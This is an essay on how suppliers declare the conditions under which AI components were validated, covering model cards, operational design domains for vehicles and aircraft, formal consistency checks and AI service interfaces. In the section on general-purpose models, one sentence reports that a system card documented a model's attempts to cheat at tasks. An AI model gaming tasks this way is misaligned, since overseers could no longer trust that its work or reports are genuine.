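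A supplier can also leave the limitations field empty, but SPDX's *AI* requires each model to have exactly one concluded licence. An SPDX record can therefore be more reliable on who may use a model than on which inputs suit it.

CycloneDX, another bill-of-materials standard, includes a model card as a structured object. MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Component::ModelCard* notes that every machine-learning model should have one, which is a recommendation and not a requirement. HexDocs' *api reference* lists separate objects for a model's inputs and outputs, its performance metrics, and considerations such as ethics and fairness. The results for Spanish messages would fit under the metrics, and the length range would fit best with the inputs. For an automatic comparison, however, supplier and integrator must also agree on how to write a minimum, a maximum and a unit. (Formats for operational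 design domains are an attempt to do this.)

A record can have a complete structure and still lack useful content. The CycloneDX records that Erfan and colleagues generated all had the required fields, and nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that software cannot check prose and may not even find the right passage, since Mamirov and colleagues counted 97 different names for sections on usage. Structured fields would let software find an entry, but they would not show whether it is true. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes combining reporting fields with information about benchmarks and logs of individual test runs. With such logs, an integrator could recount the 24 urgent Spanish messages instead of trusting the total.

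Language models can help to fill in the fields, but they leave gaps. *MetaGAI* (2026) found that one model invented almost nothing when it wrote model cards and data cards from source documents, but left out 21 per cent of the fields that it should have completed. Access to the full sources hardly helped. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions should make a dataset's creators reflect on their choices. This is a good argument for having people write the list of untested conditions, but a weak one against automating word counts.

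A declaration written in prose can also be enough if somebody reads it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted suppliers to declare their equipment's limits, but did not ask for machine-readable declarations.

Suppliers have reasons to be vague. Mamirov and colleagues point to the cost of documentation, the fear of helping competitors, poor coordination between teams and the lack of consequences for omissions. Declaring a narrow validated range may also drive customers away, whereas a general disclaimer has no such drawback. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they doubt that standardisation can prevent misleading cards in the near term. They suggest outside audits among other additional safeguards.

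There is some evidence that documentation benefits suppliers. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of similar models. But the experiment compared detailed cards with sparse ones, so it does not show that disclosing a model's limits attracts users. A supplier could get the same benefit from a long card that omits the range of inputs.

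Trade secrets are not always a good reason to withhold this information. The longer triage entry describes the test messages and results without revealing anything about the training data or the model's design. A hospital group can require such an entry before buying a model, but someone who downloads a free model has no such leverage. The law requires disclosure for some systems.

The last objection is that a general-purpose model has no bounded input domain to record. It accepts almost any text, and the model card template lets developers define the intended use as broadly as they like. Developers of large general models often publish longer documents called system cards, which cover safeguards and risks as well as the model itself. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five such models from 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations,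 including attacks by outside testers and assessments of biological and cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on the risks of autonomous action and on the model's attempts to cheat at tasks.

These tests describe part of the model's operating envelope, which is how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. A clinic could not use them to judge how well the model would sort Spanish messages. The review's summary of the five documents does not mention which languages or input lengths were tested, although a summary of main topics could leave these out. The researchers' own scoring system also emphasises safety, with 45 of its 100 points for safety evaluations and critical risks, 2 for inputs and 3 for out-of-scope uses. A supplier could therefore omit inputs and out-of-scope uses and still score 95.

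No supplier can test every use of a general model, but every supplier has tested a finite set of languages, input lengths and tasks, and can list them with the results. An integrator who instructs a general model to sort patient messages has created a component with a bounded task and become its supplier. The integrator can test that component on 12,000 messages and write the same entry as for a purpose-built classifier.

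That entry has to name the version of the underlying model, because Mamirov and colleagues report that even major changes to models rarely lead to updated documentation. The model's training history may also matter. Many open-weight models learned partly from text that other models wrote, and Chae and colleagues report that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. If the classifier learned from one model's text and the integrator uses that same model to rephrase test messages, the classifier may do better on those messages than on ones that patients write with other software.

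## Operational design domains in driving and aviation

The detailed entry for the triage classifier lists which messages the supplier tested and how well the classifier did on them, but not what should happen when a message outside that range arrives. For automated vehicles and aircraft, engineers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they designed a system to function. They describe these conditions in terms of the world, such as rainfall or road type, so people who have never seen the training data can check them. They agree on the boundary before testing and use it to determine which tests they need. When conditions cross the boundary, the system or the person supervising it must act.

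### Designed, expected and current conditions

The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 34503:2023, from the International Organization for Standardization. According to its official summary, *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard specifies a taxonomy of operating conditions and a format for writing ODDs. It applies mainly to level 3 systems, which drive the vehicle but can prompt a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which don't need this help within their ODD. A level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD.

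ISO's draft standard *Road Vehicles* (2022) divides operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in which an operator expects to use a vehicle. These may include conditions outside the ODD (FAME, *Target operational domain (TOD)*, 2024). The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions the vehicle is experiencing at a given moment. The table gives an invented example for a driverless shuttle at a hospital.

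| | ODD | TOD over a year | COD on one afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery: roads | Mapped roads with a 30 km/h limit | The same, plus 200 m with a 50 km/h limit | Mapped road, 30 km/h limit |
| Scenery: gradient | Up to 8% | Up to 6% | 2% |
| Environment: rain | Below 2.5 mm per hour | Heavier on about 40 days | 4 mm per hour |
| Environment: light | Daylight or street lights | Daylight or street lights | Dusk, street lights on |
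| Dynamic: other traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | The same, plus ambulances on emergency calls | Cars, pedestrians |
| Dynamic: own speed | Up to 25 km/h, or 15 km/h in rain | Timetable needs 20 km/h | 14 km/h |

The hospital can compare the ODD with the TOD before it buys anything. It will find that the route includes a faster road, that ambulances are outside the ODD and that the shuttle cannot keep to its timetable in the rain. It can then change the route and timetable, or ask the supplier to extend the ODD and test the extension. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted engineers to make a similar comparison between a piece of equipment's declared limits and the planned flight.

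The vehicle compares the COD with its ODD throughout every trip. In the example, the rain is too heavy, so the shuttle has to react. ISO's draft requires a vehicle to perceive the relevant conditions and compare them with its ODD. If it is about to leave the ODD, it should ask a person to take over, switch to a more limited mode or stop safely. It should also detect the boundary in advance, because a shuttle that needs a minute to reach a safe stopping place cannot wait until conditions exceed the limit. Engineers should test the vehicle inside the ODD, across the boundary and outside it, where it should not start.

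The published standard does not cover monitoring requirements or basic test procedures for the individual conditions. A supplier can therefore write a correct ODD for a vehicle that fails to detect rain. The response to a crossed boundary must also be safe for the whole system. When a value exceeded its limit on Ariane 5, the inertial reference system shut down, which was unsafe for the rocket.

*Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the ODD of a production system, the Mercedes Drive Pilot, from a March 2023 document. A driver could activate the system only on a German motorway with at least two lanes, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with visible lane markings and no tunnels. It prompted the driver to take over in heavy rain, heavy fog, snowstorms or adverse traffic conditions, and at construction sites. A driver can understand "heavy rain", but a test engineer needs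 a figure, such as the draft standard's example of 2.5 mm per hour in the shuttle's ODD.

Shakeri (2024) objects to the term "ODD taxonomy" in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. The categories in ISO 34503 describe the world in which all vehicles drive, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. Two shuttles can therefore share a taxonomy, but each needs its own ODD, and a supplier who replaces a camera has to review the ODD even if the route stays the same.

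BSI, the British standards body, published an ODD taxonomy as PAS 1883 in 2020, and this informed the international standard, ISO 34503. The 2025 edition of PAS 1883 is a guide to applying ISO 34503. It adds examples and omits the content that the ISO standard replaced. The scope of *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time.

### From the aircraft to the learned component

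The ODD of a shuttle covers its sensors, software and brakes together. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead defines the ODD for an "AI/ML constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. An aircraft maker therefore has to translate flight conditions into conditions on a learned component's inputs. Pai says the ODD at this level describes the model's input space.

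For example, the aircraft-level ODD for a landing system that finds the runway in camera images might allow distances from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles. The runway appears nearly 40 times as wide at the near end as at the far end, so the training and test images have to cover runways of all the sizes in between. Engineers can calculate these sizes from the aircraft's position and the camera's geometry, but they cannot calculate every visible effect of "clear daylight" this way.

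EASA publishes its guidance in concept papers, the latest from 2024. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe counts 72 objectives for machine-learning systems in the agency's publications. Pai notes that regulatory publications expected to inform aviation rulemaking already propose linking a model's performance measures to the aircraft's safety targets.

An industry standard is also in preparation, but aircraft makers are still working from drafts. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it as one document with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and a report on use cases as due in June 2027.

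*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) follows the draft standard and EASA's concept paper. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for total weight, so operators add up the weights of the airframe, crew, fuel and payload, which gives a very cautious figure. The paper's component estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, which it reads twice a second over 25 time steps.

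The ODD gives each parameter a minimum and a maximum. These limits can be narrower than the sensor's range if the data cover part of that range too thinly or the model performs poorly there. Rules can also exclude combinations of values. If an input is outside the ODD, the component marks its output as invalid. The systems that use the weight estimate must be able to process this mark, unlike the on-board computer of Ariane 5.

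Narrowing an ODD where the model does badly is sensible, but it can undermine the agreement to fix the boundary before testing. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 per cent of test inputs and the supplier excludes the regions where most of the errors fell. The model's error rate will then look lower, partly because the supplier chose the boundary to fit that test set. ISO's draft allows developers to adjust an ODD repeatedly during development. Developers who do this need new test data for the final version.

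Valot and colleagues required an average error below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and the model achieved 1.9 per cent. They calculated that they needed at least 1,811 test samples for a reliable average, and they had 2,110. But an average can be reliable even if large parts of the ODD contain no test samples. Dividing each of the 14 parameters into just "low" and "high" gives 16,384 combinations, about eight times the number of test samples. Many of these combinations are physically impossible or rare, but limits on single parameters are not enough to identify them.

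The planned system therefore also includes a detector for inputs unlike the training data. The detector would itself be a learned model, of a type the draft standard does not yet cover.

### Differences between the ODD and the training data

An ODD describes the world, but a model receives only its inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sets of inputs: those that comply with the ODD, those that resemble the training data, and those on which the model is right (the "model scope"). Each set can contain inputs that the others lack.

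One example is a runway detector for landing aircraft. Its operational design domain (ODD) requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image, in clear daylight and without bad weather. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone sets limits on six quantities, including distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), descent angle (2.2 to 3.8 degrees) and roll (at most 10 degrees to either side).

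An image can meet all these conditions and still be unlike the training data, for example if the camera is out of focus on a clear day. When the researchers applied moderate blur to 2,212 test images, the detector's error rate rose from 20.2 to 42.1 per cent, by a strict criterion for locating the runway. The blur did not change the recorded positions of the aircraft, so a check of the approach cone could not detect the problem.

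Dario and colleagues also found training images outside the ODD. They checked a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images against the approach cone, and only 64 per cent were inside it. If a detector had been trained on the whole collection, many images from outside the ODD would have resembled its training data. They removed the images outside the cone before training so that the training data would represent the ODD.

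They could not check the rest of the ODD because the collection records the aircraft's position and the approximate time of day, but not the weather. A supplier can write "no fog" into an ODD, but nobody can enforce it without a separate source of fog data.

The boundary of the approach cone was also a poor guide to where the detector failed. Dario and colleagues' figures imply that it made an error on about 20 per cent of test images inside the cone and 22 per cent of those outside it, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejecting every image outside the cone would have prevented 23 per cent of the errors but also discarded 20 per cent of the correct results. The boundary is still useful because it marks where the supplier's claims end, but an integrator cannot assume that a component works everywhere inside its ODD or fails as soon as it leaves.

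### Combinations of conditions

Each attribute added to an ODD multiplies the number of combinations the ODD allows. If a supplier describes a vehicle's surroundings with five attributes (road type, weather, light, traffic and speed) and gives each four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. A sixth attribute with four values raises the number to 4,096.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in a cell is below 5 per cent, a supplier needs 59 independent tests there without an error. Testing 1,024 cells this way takes 60,416 tests. Most safety functions would need a limit far below 5 per cent, which would require even more tests.

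Some cells can be removed because they cannot occur. Rabe's example is a car crossing a motorway, and his proposed method excludes such cases by logical rules. Suppliers can also use combinatorial testing, which selects a few cells that together contain every pair of values. For five attributes with four values each, 16 cells are enough. These will reveal a fault that always occurs on wet roads at night, but they include only a quarter of the possible value combinations for any three attributes, so they could easily miss a fault that needs a wet road, low sun and a cyclist.

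Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects to combinatorial testing of learned components for a different reason. Engineers can correct a fault in ordinary software once a single test has exposed it. But a learned component will always make some errors, so testers need to know how often it makes them, and they cannot learn this from 16 cells chosen for variety.

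### Omitted conditions

Experts can include only the conditions they think of. According to ISO's draft, no ODD will in practice cover everything in the place where a vehicle is used. The taxonomy has also needed additions. The 2025 edition of PAS 1883 extends the attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

One defence is to list the permitted conditions instead of the forbidden ones. If the ODD permits only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, a horse on the road is outside it even though nobody considered horses when writing it. Shakeri's summary of the Mercedes system lists both permitted and forbidden conditions but does not mention hail, so a reader cannot tell from it whether hail is permitted.

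Another defence in the draft is a rule, absent from model cards, that a broad term includes everything under it. A supplier who writes "rain" claims that the vehicle can cope with all rain, including a downpour. This discourages vague entries, because leaving out a limit widens the supplier's claim.

Neither defence helps with an attribute that is missing from the ODD. If the ODD has no entry for pictures on vehicles, a bus with life-size photographs of pedestrians on its side complies with the ODD. The draft allows developers to add attributes later, but someone usually has to encounter the problem first. Comparing inputs with the training data can help, because it does not require anyone to have named the unusual attribute.

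### Frequencies and dataset coverage

An ODD specifies which conditions may occur but not how often, yet a test score depends on how often each condition appears in the test data, as it did with the vision model's daylight and night images. In Wiesbrock's example, two testers each cover the whole domain of a cat-and-dog classifier but in opposite proportions, and they measure accuracies of 94 and 86 per cent.

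Safety targets also depend on how often inputs occur. In Pai's example of a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs, the learned component's failure probability could be at most 4 in 10,000 per flight. The target for each sign was half that, because a flight passes two such signs on average. At an airport where a flight passes eight, a component that just meets this target would have four times the allowed failure probability per flight, although every sign is inside its ODD.

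Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the ODD. Engineers first describe the domain as a structured list of objects, properties and relations, which divides it into cells. Each cell then receives a probability of occurring. There can be thousands of cells, too many to assign by hand, so the engineers specify only how often each value occurs overall and how one attribute depends on another. An algorithm then calculates the cell probabilities. In his main example, automatic trains, the curvature of the track depends on the type of line, since high-speed lines have no tight bends and regional lines have many.

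Dependencies between conditions can matter as much as how often each condition occurs overall. Suppose it snows on 5 per cent of days, always in winter. If an engineer treated snow and season as independent, the model would put snowy summer days and snowy winter days at 1.25 per cent of the year each. The true figures are zero for summer and 5 per cent for winter, so a test set drawn from this model would contain only a quarter of the snowy winter days it should.

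With a correct model, a supplier can draw test cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many it needs to meet a given accuracy target. The cells should be small enough that the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, but reports that even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments.

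Tests that sample conditions in realistic proportions are poor at finding rare but dangerous combinations. If five conditions each occur 10 per cent of the time and are independent, all five coincide in one case in 100,000. A realistic sample of 10,000 tests would probably not include that combination. Suppliers can test such combinations separately, then weight the results by how often each combination occurs.

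The probabilities also depend on location. A shuttle in Bergen drives through more rain than one in Seville, even if both have the same ODD. The supplier can declare how often each condition occurred in its tests, but the operator has to supply the frequencies for the TOD.

Rabe's proposal describes the ODD as a set of scenarios, each consisting of the vehicle, other moving objects and the environment, and assigns every data point to the scenarios it represents. Developers can then check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the proportions are right. For example, a dataset of 12,000 images with at least one image for each of 1,024 cells would pass the first check, but would average only about 12 images per cell, far fewer than the 59 error-free tests needed to show an error rate below 5 per cent.

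The same assignment can reveal data that belong to no scenario, like the images outside the approach cone. This is still a research plan. Rabe intends to test the method on three public driving datasets and measure whether a model performs as well after unnecessary data are removed.

### Text and other services

Suppliers of language software have no agreed taxonomy of conditions to build on. Even extending the ODD approach from cars to drones was difficult. *Comprehensive multi-environment operational design domain taxonomy for intelligent systems safety design* (2023) found no satisfactory way in the existing ODD literature to describe the environments in which a drone may fly, and set out to build a more general taxonomy. The messages, contracts and customer calls that language software processes have even less in common with roads than those environments do.

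A supplier and an integrator can still agree on a list for one service. For the triage classifier, the list could include the patient's age, the language and length of the message, and whether the patient typed it, dictated it or had software rephrase it. A program can measure the length and usually identify the language, and the clinic's records contain the patient's age, but nobody can reliably tell from the text whether a language model has rephrased it.

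Conditions that software cannot observe are still useful before deployment. A clinic whose app offers to rephrase every message knows that its TOD includes rephrased messages, and it can ask for tests on them. But the software cannot act on such a condition when a particular message arrives. A vehicle can get evidence from sources other than the camera image, such as a rain sensor or a map, while software that processes text often has only the message itself.

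Medical imaging is closer to driving in this respect, because a hospital knows how it made each scan. The requirements of the lung nodule detector tested by Tsuchiya and colleagues left out radiation dose and reconstruction method, although both strongly affected what it found. A hospital could check both before sending a scan to the detector.

The duty to act transfers well to services with a safe alternative. The clinic can send any message outside the ODD to a nurse unsorted, which works if only a few per cent of messages are affected. If the ODD covers only English and 40 per cent of messages are in Spanish, nurses will have to sort at least 40 per cent of all messages, and the clinic may decide that the classifier is not worth buying. Live interpreting has no equally simple alternative, because a conversation cannot wait while the service looks for a human interpreter.

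A supplier who offers a general-purpose language model for any text, without stating conditions, implicitly claims an unlimited operational design domain, like a level 5 vehicle's. Only an integrator who limits the model to one task can replace this claim with a testable list of operating conditions.

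## Exchanging machine-readable domain specifications between suppliers and integrators

The hospital in the shuttle example could compare its TOD with the supplier's ODD by eye because each had only six rows. With hundreds of attributes, and limits that depend on one another, comparing by eye becomes slow and unreliable. Software can do the comparison if both companies write their conditions in the same format. In April 2025, ASAM, a non-profit association of car makers, suppliers, tool vendors and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 of such a format for the car industry, called OpenODD.

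### The OpenODD format

According to ASAM (2025), the core of the standard is a data model in UML, a notation for diagrams that show how pieces of data relate. The model defines how to structure a taxonomy, a hierarchy of terms such as weather, rain and heavy rain. It also has rules that include or exclude conditions, which authors can group into modules. The standard covers TODs and CODs as well as ODDs, so a supplier and an integrator can give their statements the same structure.

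An author can write an OpenODD specification in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), in tables such as spreadsheets, or in OpenSCENARIO DSL, ASAM's language for test scenarios. Because all three forms follow the same model, software can translate one into another. A regulator could read an ODD as a spreadsheet while a test engineer uses the same ODD in the scenario language. According to ASAM's description of OpenODD, the format is mainly for computers, whereas ISO 34503's ODD format uses structured natural language for human readers.

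OpenODD does not prescribe a taxonomy, and according to slides by Shakeri (2024), ASAM does not intend to develop another one. Companies can use the terms of ISO 34503 or their own, so two valid OpenODD files may have different names for the same condition.

A concept paper that ASAM published before the standard explains that every situation has to be either inside or outside the ODD, so its writers must choose how to treat conditions they do not mention. Restrictive mode places these conditions outside the ODD, while permissive mode places them inside, so an empty permissive ODD allows everything in the taxonomy. The paper recommends restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole and warns that a permissive ODD with no entry for lane width would imply that the vehicle can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that the mode can also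 be set for a single attribute.

An alternative to OpenODD is to write ODDs in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, as Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) do in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. Their template gives each attribute a type and a permitted range, and Pkl rejects values outside that range. An author has to state whether traffic drives on the left or the right, because that field has no default. Lane width defaults to 2.7 metres, which becomes part of the ODD if nobody changes it. Skoglund and colleagues therefore advise authors to set safety-critical values explicitly.

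### Evidence of adoption

Most public evidence that companies use OpenODD comes from Volkswagen, which helped to write it. In May 2025, Richter, who manages ODD engineering at Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division, still called the ODD a new concept "without real best practice" in *From an idea to an implemented standard* (Richter, 2025). The same month he led a workshop, *Specifying an ODD*, on combining many teams' contributions into one machine-readable ODD, but the announcement does not mention OpenODD.

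*Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he was describing an implementation of OpenODD at MOIA America, Volkswagen's affiliate for autonomous transport. Volkswagen's tools validate taxonomies and modules and pass the results to software that manages test scenarios and requirements. Richter has announced a talk for November 2026, *Utilize geodata to shape the service of ADS using ASAM OpenODD*, on turning geographic data into CODs and checking whether a road network suits a driving system. Such a check is close to comparing a TOD with an ODD, but the abstract gives no results.

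Other organisations have kept their own methods. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that also helped to write OpenODD, says in an undated description that its ODD software uses a custom model. The NDS Association, which develops a map format for vehicles, has a design in which a server evaluates the ODD conditions and marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited, without sending the ODD to the vehicle. This is simpler for the vehicle, but an integrator who sees only the result cannot tell which condition caused it.

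None of these accounts describes two companies exchanging OpenODD files and using them to accept or reject a component. Even companies that adopt the standard may read it differently. Speakers at the seminar Iggulden reported on blamed fragmentation in the industry on inconsistent interpretations of ASAM's specifications.

### Checking a parking situation

Once the conditions are in a formal notation, a program can test them for contradictions and compare them with a particular situation. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that does both. The tool translates YAML files in a format close to OpenODD's into logic and passes the result to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 searches for values of the variables that make all the statements true, and returns SAT (satisfiable) if such values exist and UNSAT if they do not.

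For the consistency check, the solver receives only the ODD. If one team's module requires a speed of at least 60 km/h and another limits the vehicle to 50 km/h, no situation satisfies both and the solver returns UNSAT. It returns SAT if the ODD permits even one situation, so passing the check does not mean that the limits are sensible.

The second check adds the COD. Rafie and colleagues demonstrate it on an industrially motivated example, a parking assistant whose ODD combines two modules:

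Supported = (length > 12) ∧ curve

Unsupported = (surface = puddle ∨ surface = snow) ∧ (location = shoulder ∨ location = partly in lane)

ODD = Supported ∧ ¬Unsupported

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The parking area's length is in metres, and "partly in lane" means partly in the vehicle's own lane. In the COD, the parking area is 13 metres long and on a curve, the surface is covered in snow, and the location is the shoulder.

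The length and the curve make Supported true. Snow satisfies the first bracket of Unsupported and the shoulder satisfies the second, so Unsupported is also true. The ODD requires Unsupported to be false, so the solver returns UNSAT, meaning the situation is outside the ODD. Users can choose which modules the tool checks, and if they choose only Supported, the solver returns SAT.

A missing value can also produce a misleading SAT. Suppose the system doesn't know the location and the COD leaves it out. The solver can then choose any location, so it chooses one that isn't on the list. This makes Unsupported false, and the answer is SAT. That answer means only that the situation could be inside the ODD.

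The example also shows how easily an author can permit too much. The ODD excludes snow only at the two listed locations because "and" joins surface and location. An author who meant to exclude every snowy surface and every parking area on the shoulder should have written "or". The table compares the two versions for parking areas that meet the conditions on length and curve.

| Surface | Location | With "and" | With "or" |
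|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Shoulder | Outside | Outside |
| Snow | Marked bay | Inside | Outside |
| Dry | Shoulder | Inside | Outside |
| Dry | Marked bay | Inside | Inside |

Rafie and colleagues don't say which version the system's designers intended, and the consistency check can't reveal it because both versions are satisfiable. An engineer can find the problem by stating the intention separately. If the assistant must never park on snow, the engineer can use the solver to search for a situation that satisfies both the ODD and "surface = snow". The solver will return the marked bay for the version with "and", but nothing for the version with "or".

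The list of excluded surfaces has a similar gap. It includes puddles and snow but not ice, so the ODD permits parking on an icy shoulder. A list of permitted surfaces would have ruled this out.

Specialists make such slips too. ASAM's concept paper uses two draft notations to express the rule that a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The first version is correct. The second excludes high speeds in heavy fog but, read literally, also excludes low speeds, which would leave the vehicle no permitted speed in those conditions.

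Rafie and colleagues evaluated their tool with 145 tests that compared its translations with the expected output. They also ran it on 10 to 5,000 CODs, with a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of CODs. They report that the tool worked on a car maker's own specifications, which confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing. The evaluation supports the claim that the tool translates correctly. They did not test whether engineers write better ODDs with it, or whether the values in a COD match the real road.

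### Comparing a whole TOD with an ODD

Checking one COD at a time cannot show that a vehicle suits a hospital or a city, because the TOD contains too many situations to list. An integrator can instead ask the solver for a counterexample, which is a condition in the TOD but not in the ODD:

TOD ∧ ¬ODD

If the result is SAT, the solver can return the values it found, which give the integrator at least one condition the component does not cover. If the result is UNSAT, the whole TOD lies inside the ODD. UNSAT is therefore the good result here, unlike in the two earlier checks, where it was the bad one. VeriODD does not offer this check, but the check needs only the same kind of solver, and ASAM's concept paper already uses this formula to define the difference between two ODDs.

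Suppose an operator wants to use the parking assistant in parking areas 13 to 20 metres long, all on curves. The surface may be dry or snowy, and the location may be a marked bay or the shoulder. The solver could return a 13-metre area on a snowy shoulder. If the operator then adds a rule to the TOD that forbids parking on the shoulder in snow, the solver returns UNSAT. This result holds for every length between 13 and 20 metres, which no number of checks on individual CODs could establish.

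The TOD needs a consistency check before the comparison. If it contains a contradiction, such as rain both above 5 mm and below 3 mm per hour, no situation satisfies it, so the solver cannot find a counterexample and the comparison succeeds with any ODD.

The same formula also handles the missing location. If an engineer treats the incomplete COD as a small TOD, the solver will return the shoulder as a counterexample, which shows that the system may be outside its ODD.

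ASAM's concept paper compares a city with an automated vehicle's ODD. High traffic density is expected in the city, but the vehicle can handle at most medium density. The vehicle can't cope with cyclists, and only lorries are excluded from the city. The city also has fog and snow, which are missing from the vehicle's ODD. The paper concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there.

The paper's list of gaps appears to be incomplete. The city's roads include on- and off-ramps and motorway entries and exits, and the vehicle's ODD mentions neither. If that ODD is restrictive, these are further gaps that a solver would find but a human reader can miss. They are not gaps if it is permissive, so the two sides have to exchange the mode (restrictive or permissive) along with the conditions.

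Speed is a harder case. The city's maximum of 60 km/h describes the surrounding traffic, while the vehicle's maximum of 50 km/h is its own top speed. A solver that treated both as the same attribute would report a counterexample, but according to the paper, the vehicle only has to cope with traffic at 60 km/h, not reach that speed itself. The vehicle's ODD should use a separate attribute, with a different name, to specify whether it can cope with such traffic.

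Even a correct UNSAT does not guarantee good performance, because the comparison ignores how often each condition occurs.

### Chains of components

The same search works for two components in a chain. The integrator looks for a value that the upstream supplier says may occur and the downstream supplier does not accept:

Upstream output range ∧ ¬Downstream input range

Nobody made this kind of comparison for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5.

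The comparison is useful only if the two suppliers mean the same thing by their attributes. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* warns that engineering teams can misunderstand each other because the usual definition of an ODD leaves "operating condition" undefined. In the following invented example, a speech enhancer supplies recordings to a speech recogniser, and both suppliers declare how much louder than the noise the speech must be.

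| | Enhancer's output | Recogniser's input |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute name | clarity | snr |
| Declared range | At least 12 | At least 12 |
| Unit | None (ratio of speech power to noise power) | Decibels |
| Measurement | Over the whole recording | In every second |

If an engineer enters these declarations unchanged, the solver treats "clarity" and "snr" as unrelated. It can combine a clarity of 12 with an snr of 0 and report a counterexample that may not exist. If the engineer gives both attributes the same name, the comparison succeeds because both ranges begin at 12.

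That result is wrong because a power ratio of 12 is only 10.8 decibels. The enhancer would have to guarantee a ratio of about 16 to reach 12 decibels. ASAM's concept paper requires a unit for every number except a pure ratio. The enhancer's figure is a pure ratio, so that rule would not have prevented the mistake.

With a ratio of 16, the units agree, but the ratio is still measured over different periods. Suppose the speech in a ten-second recording is equally loud throughout, but all the noise falls in one second, perhaps when a door slams. The ratio can be 16 over the whole recording but only 1.6, or 2 decibels, in that second, so the recording meets the enhancer's declaration but violates the recogniser's.

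Existing tools do not reliably prevent confusion about units. The parking ODD gives the minimum length as 12 m, but VeriODD's translation keeps only the 12, and the COD gives 13 without a unit. If a sensor measured in feet, it could report 13 for an area 4 metres long, and the area would pass the check. The Pkl example by Skoglund and colleagues sets a speed limit of 15.0 without a unit. A reader who expected kilometres per hour would read this as 15 km/h, but under the concept paper's rule that missing units are SI units, it means 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h.

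The enhancer's declared output also depends on its input. The ratio of 16 may hold only for recordings that were not too noisy before enhancement, so the integrator has to check the connection into the enhancer as well as the one out of it. Because the enhancer is a learned component, its supplier has probably measured the output on test recordings and cannot guarantee it for every recording. If 98 per cent of them reached the declared ratio, a solver that treats the range as certain will not account for the other 2 per cent. The concept paper proposes optional entries for probability and uncertainty, which would at least let the supplier declare that figure.

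A shared vocabulary can also lack an attribute that affects performance. An enhancer could meet every declared noise limit and still add artefacts that make the recogniser perform worse.

### What AI service interfaces declare

Suppliers of AI services already publish machine-readable descriptions, although for purposes other than specifying a component's domain. OpenAPI, a common format for online services, lets people and computers discover what a service can do. Two newer protocols serve language models and agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a model call outside tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents find each other through a file called an agent card.

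| | Types | Purpose and skills | Field for the validated input range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPI 3.1 | Schema with data types, permitted values, minimum and maximum | Free-text summary and description | None |
| MCP, 2025 versions | Schema for a tool's input and, optionally, its output | Tool's name and free-text description | None |
| A2A agent card, 2025 versions | Media types, such as plain text | List of skills with descriptions, tags and examples | None |

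The minimum and maximum in a schema define which requests are valid, not the component's operating envelope. Suppose the supplier of the triage classifier describes its API in OpenAPI and limits messages to 2,000 characters. A customer cannot tell whether the limit comes from the server's memory or from the longest message in the test set. The supplier could add a field for the message's language and permit only English and Spanish, but the schema has no standard place to record that the classifier performs worse in Spanish.

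In MCP, the free-text description can have more effect than in a model card because the language model uses it to choose between tools. A description that limits the classifier to messages from adults may keep the model from sending it a message about a child. But the protocol doesn't enforce this limit, and the model's input may not include the patient's age. The examples in an agent card are also limited, because they show typical requests for a skill but not the limits of what the supplier tested.

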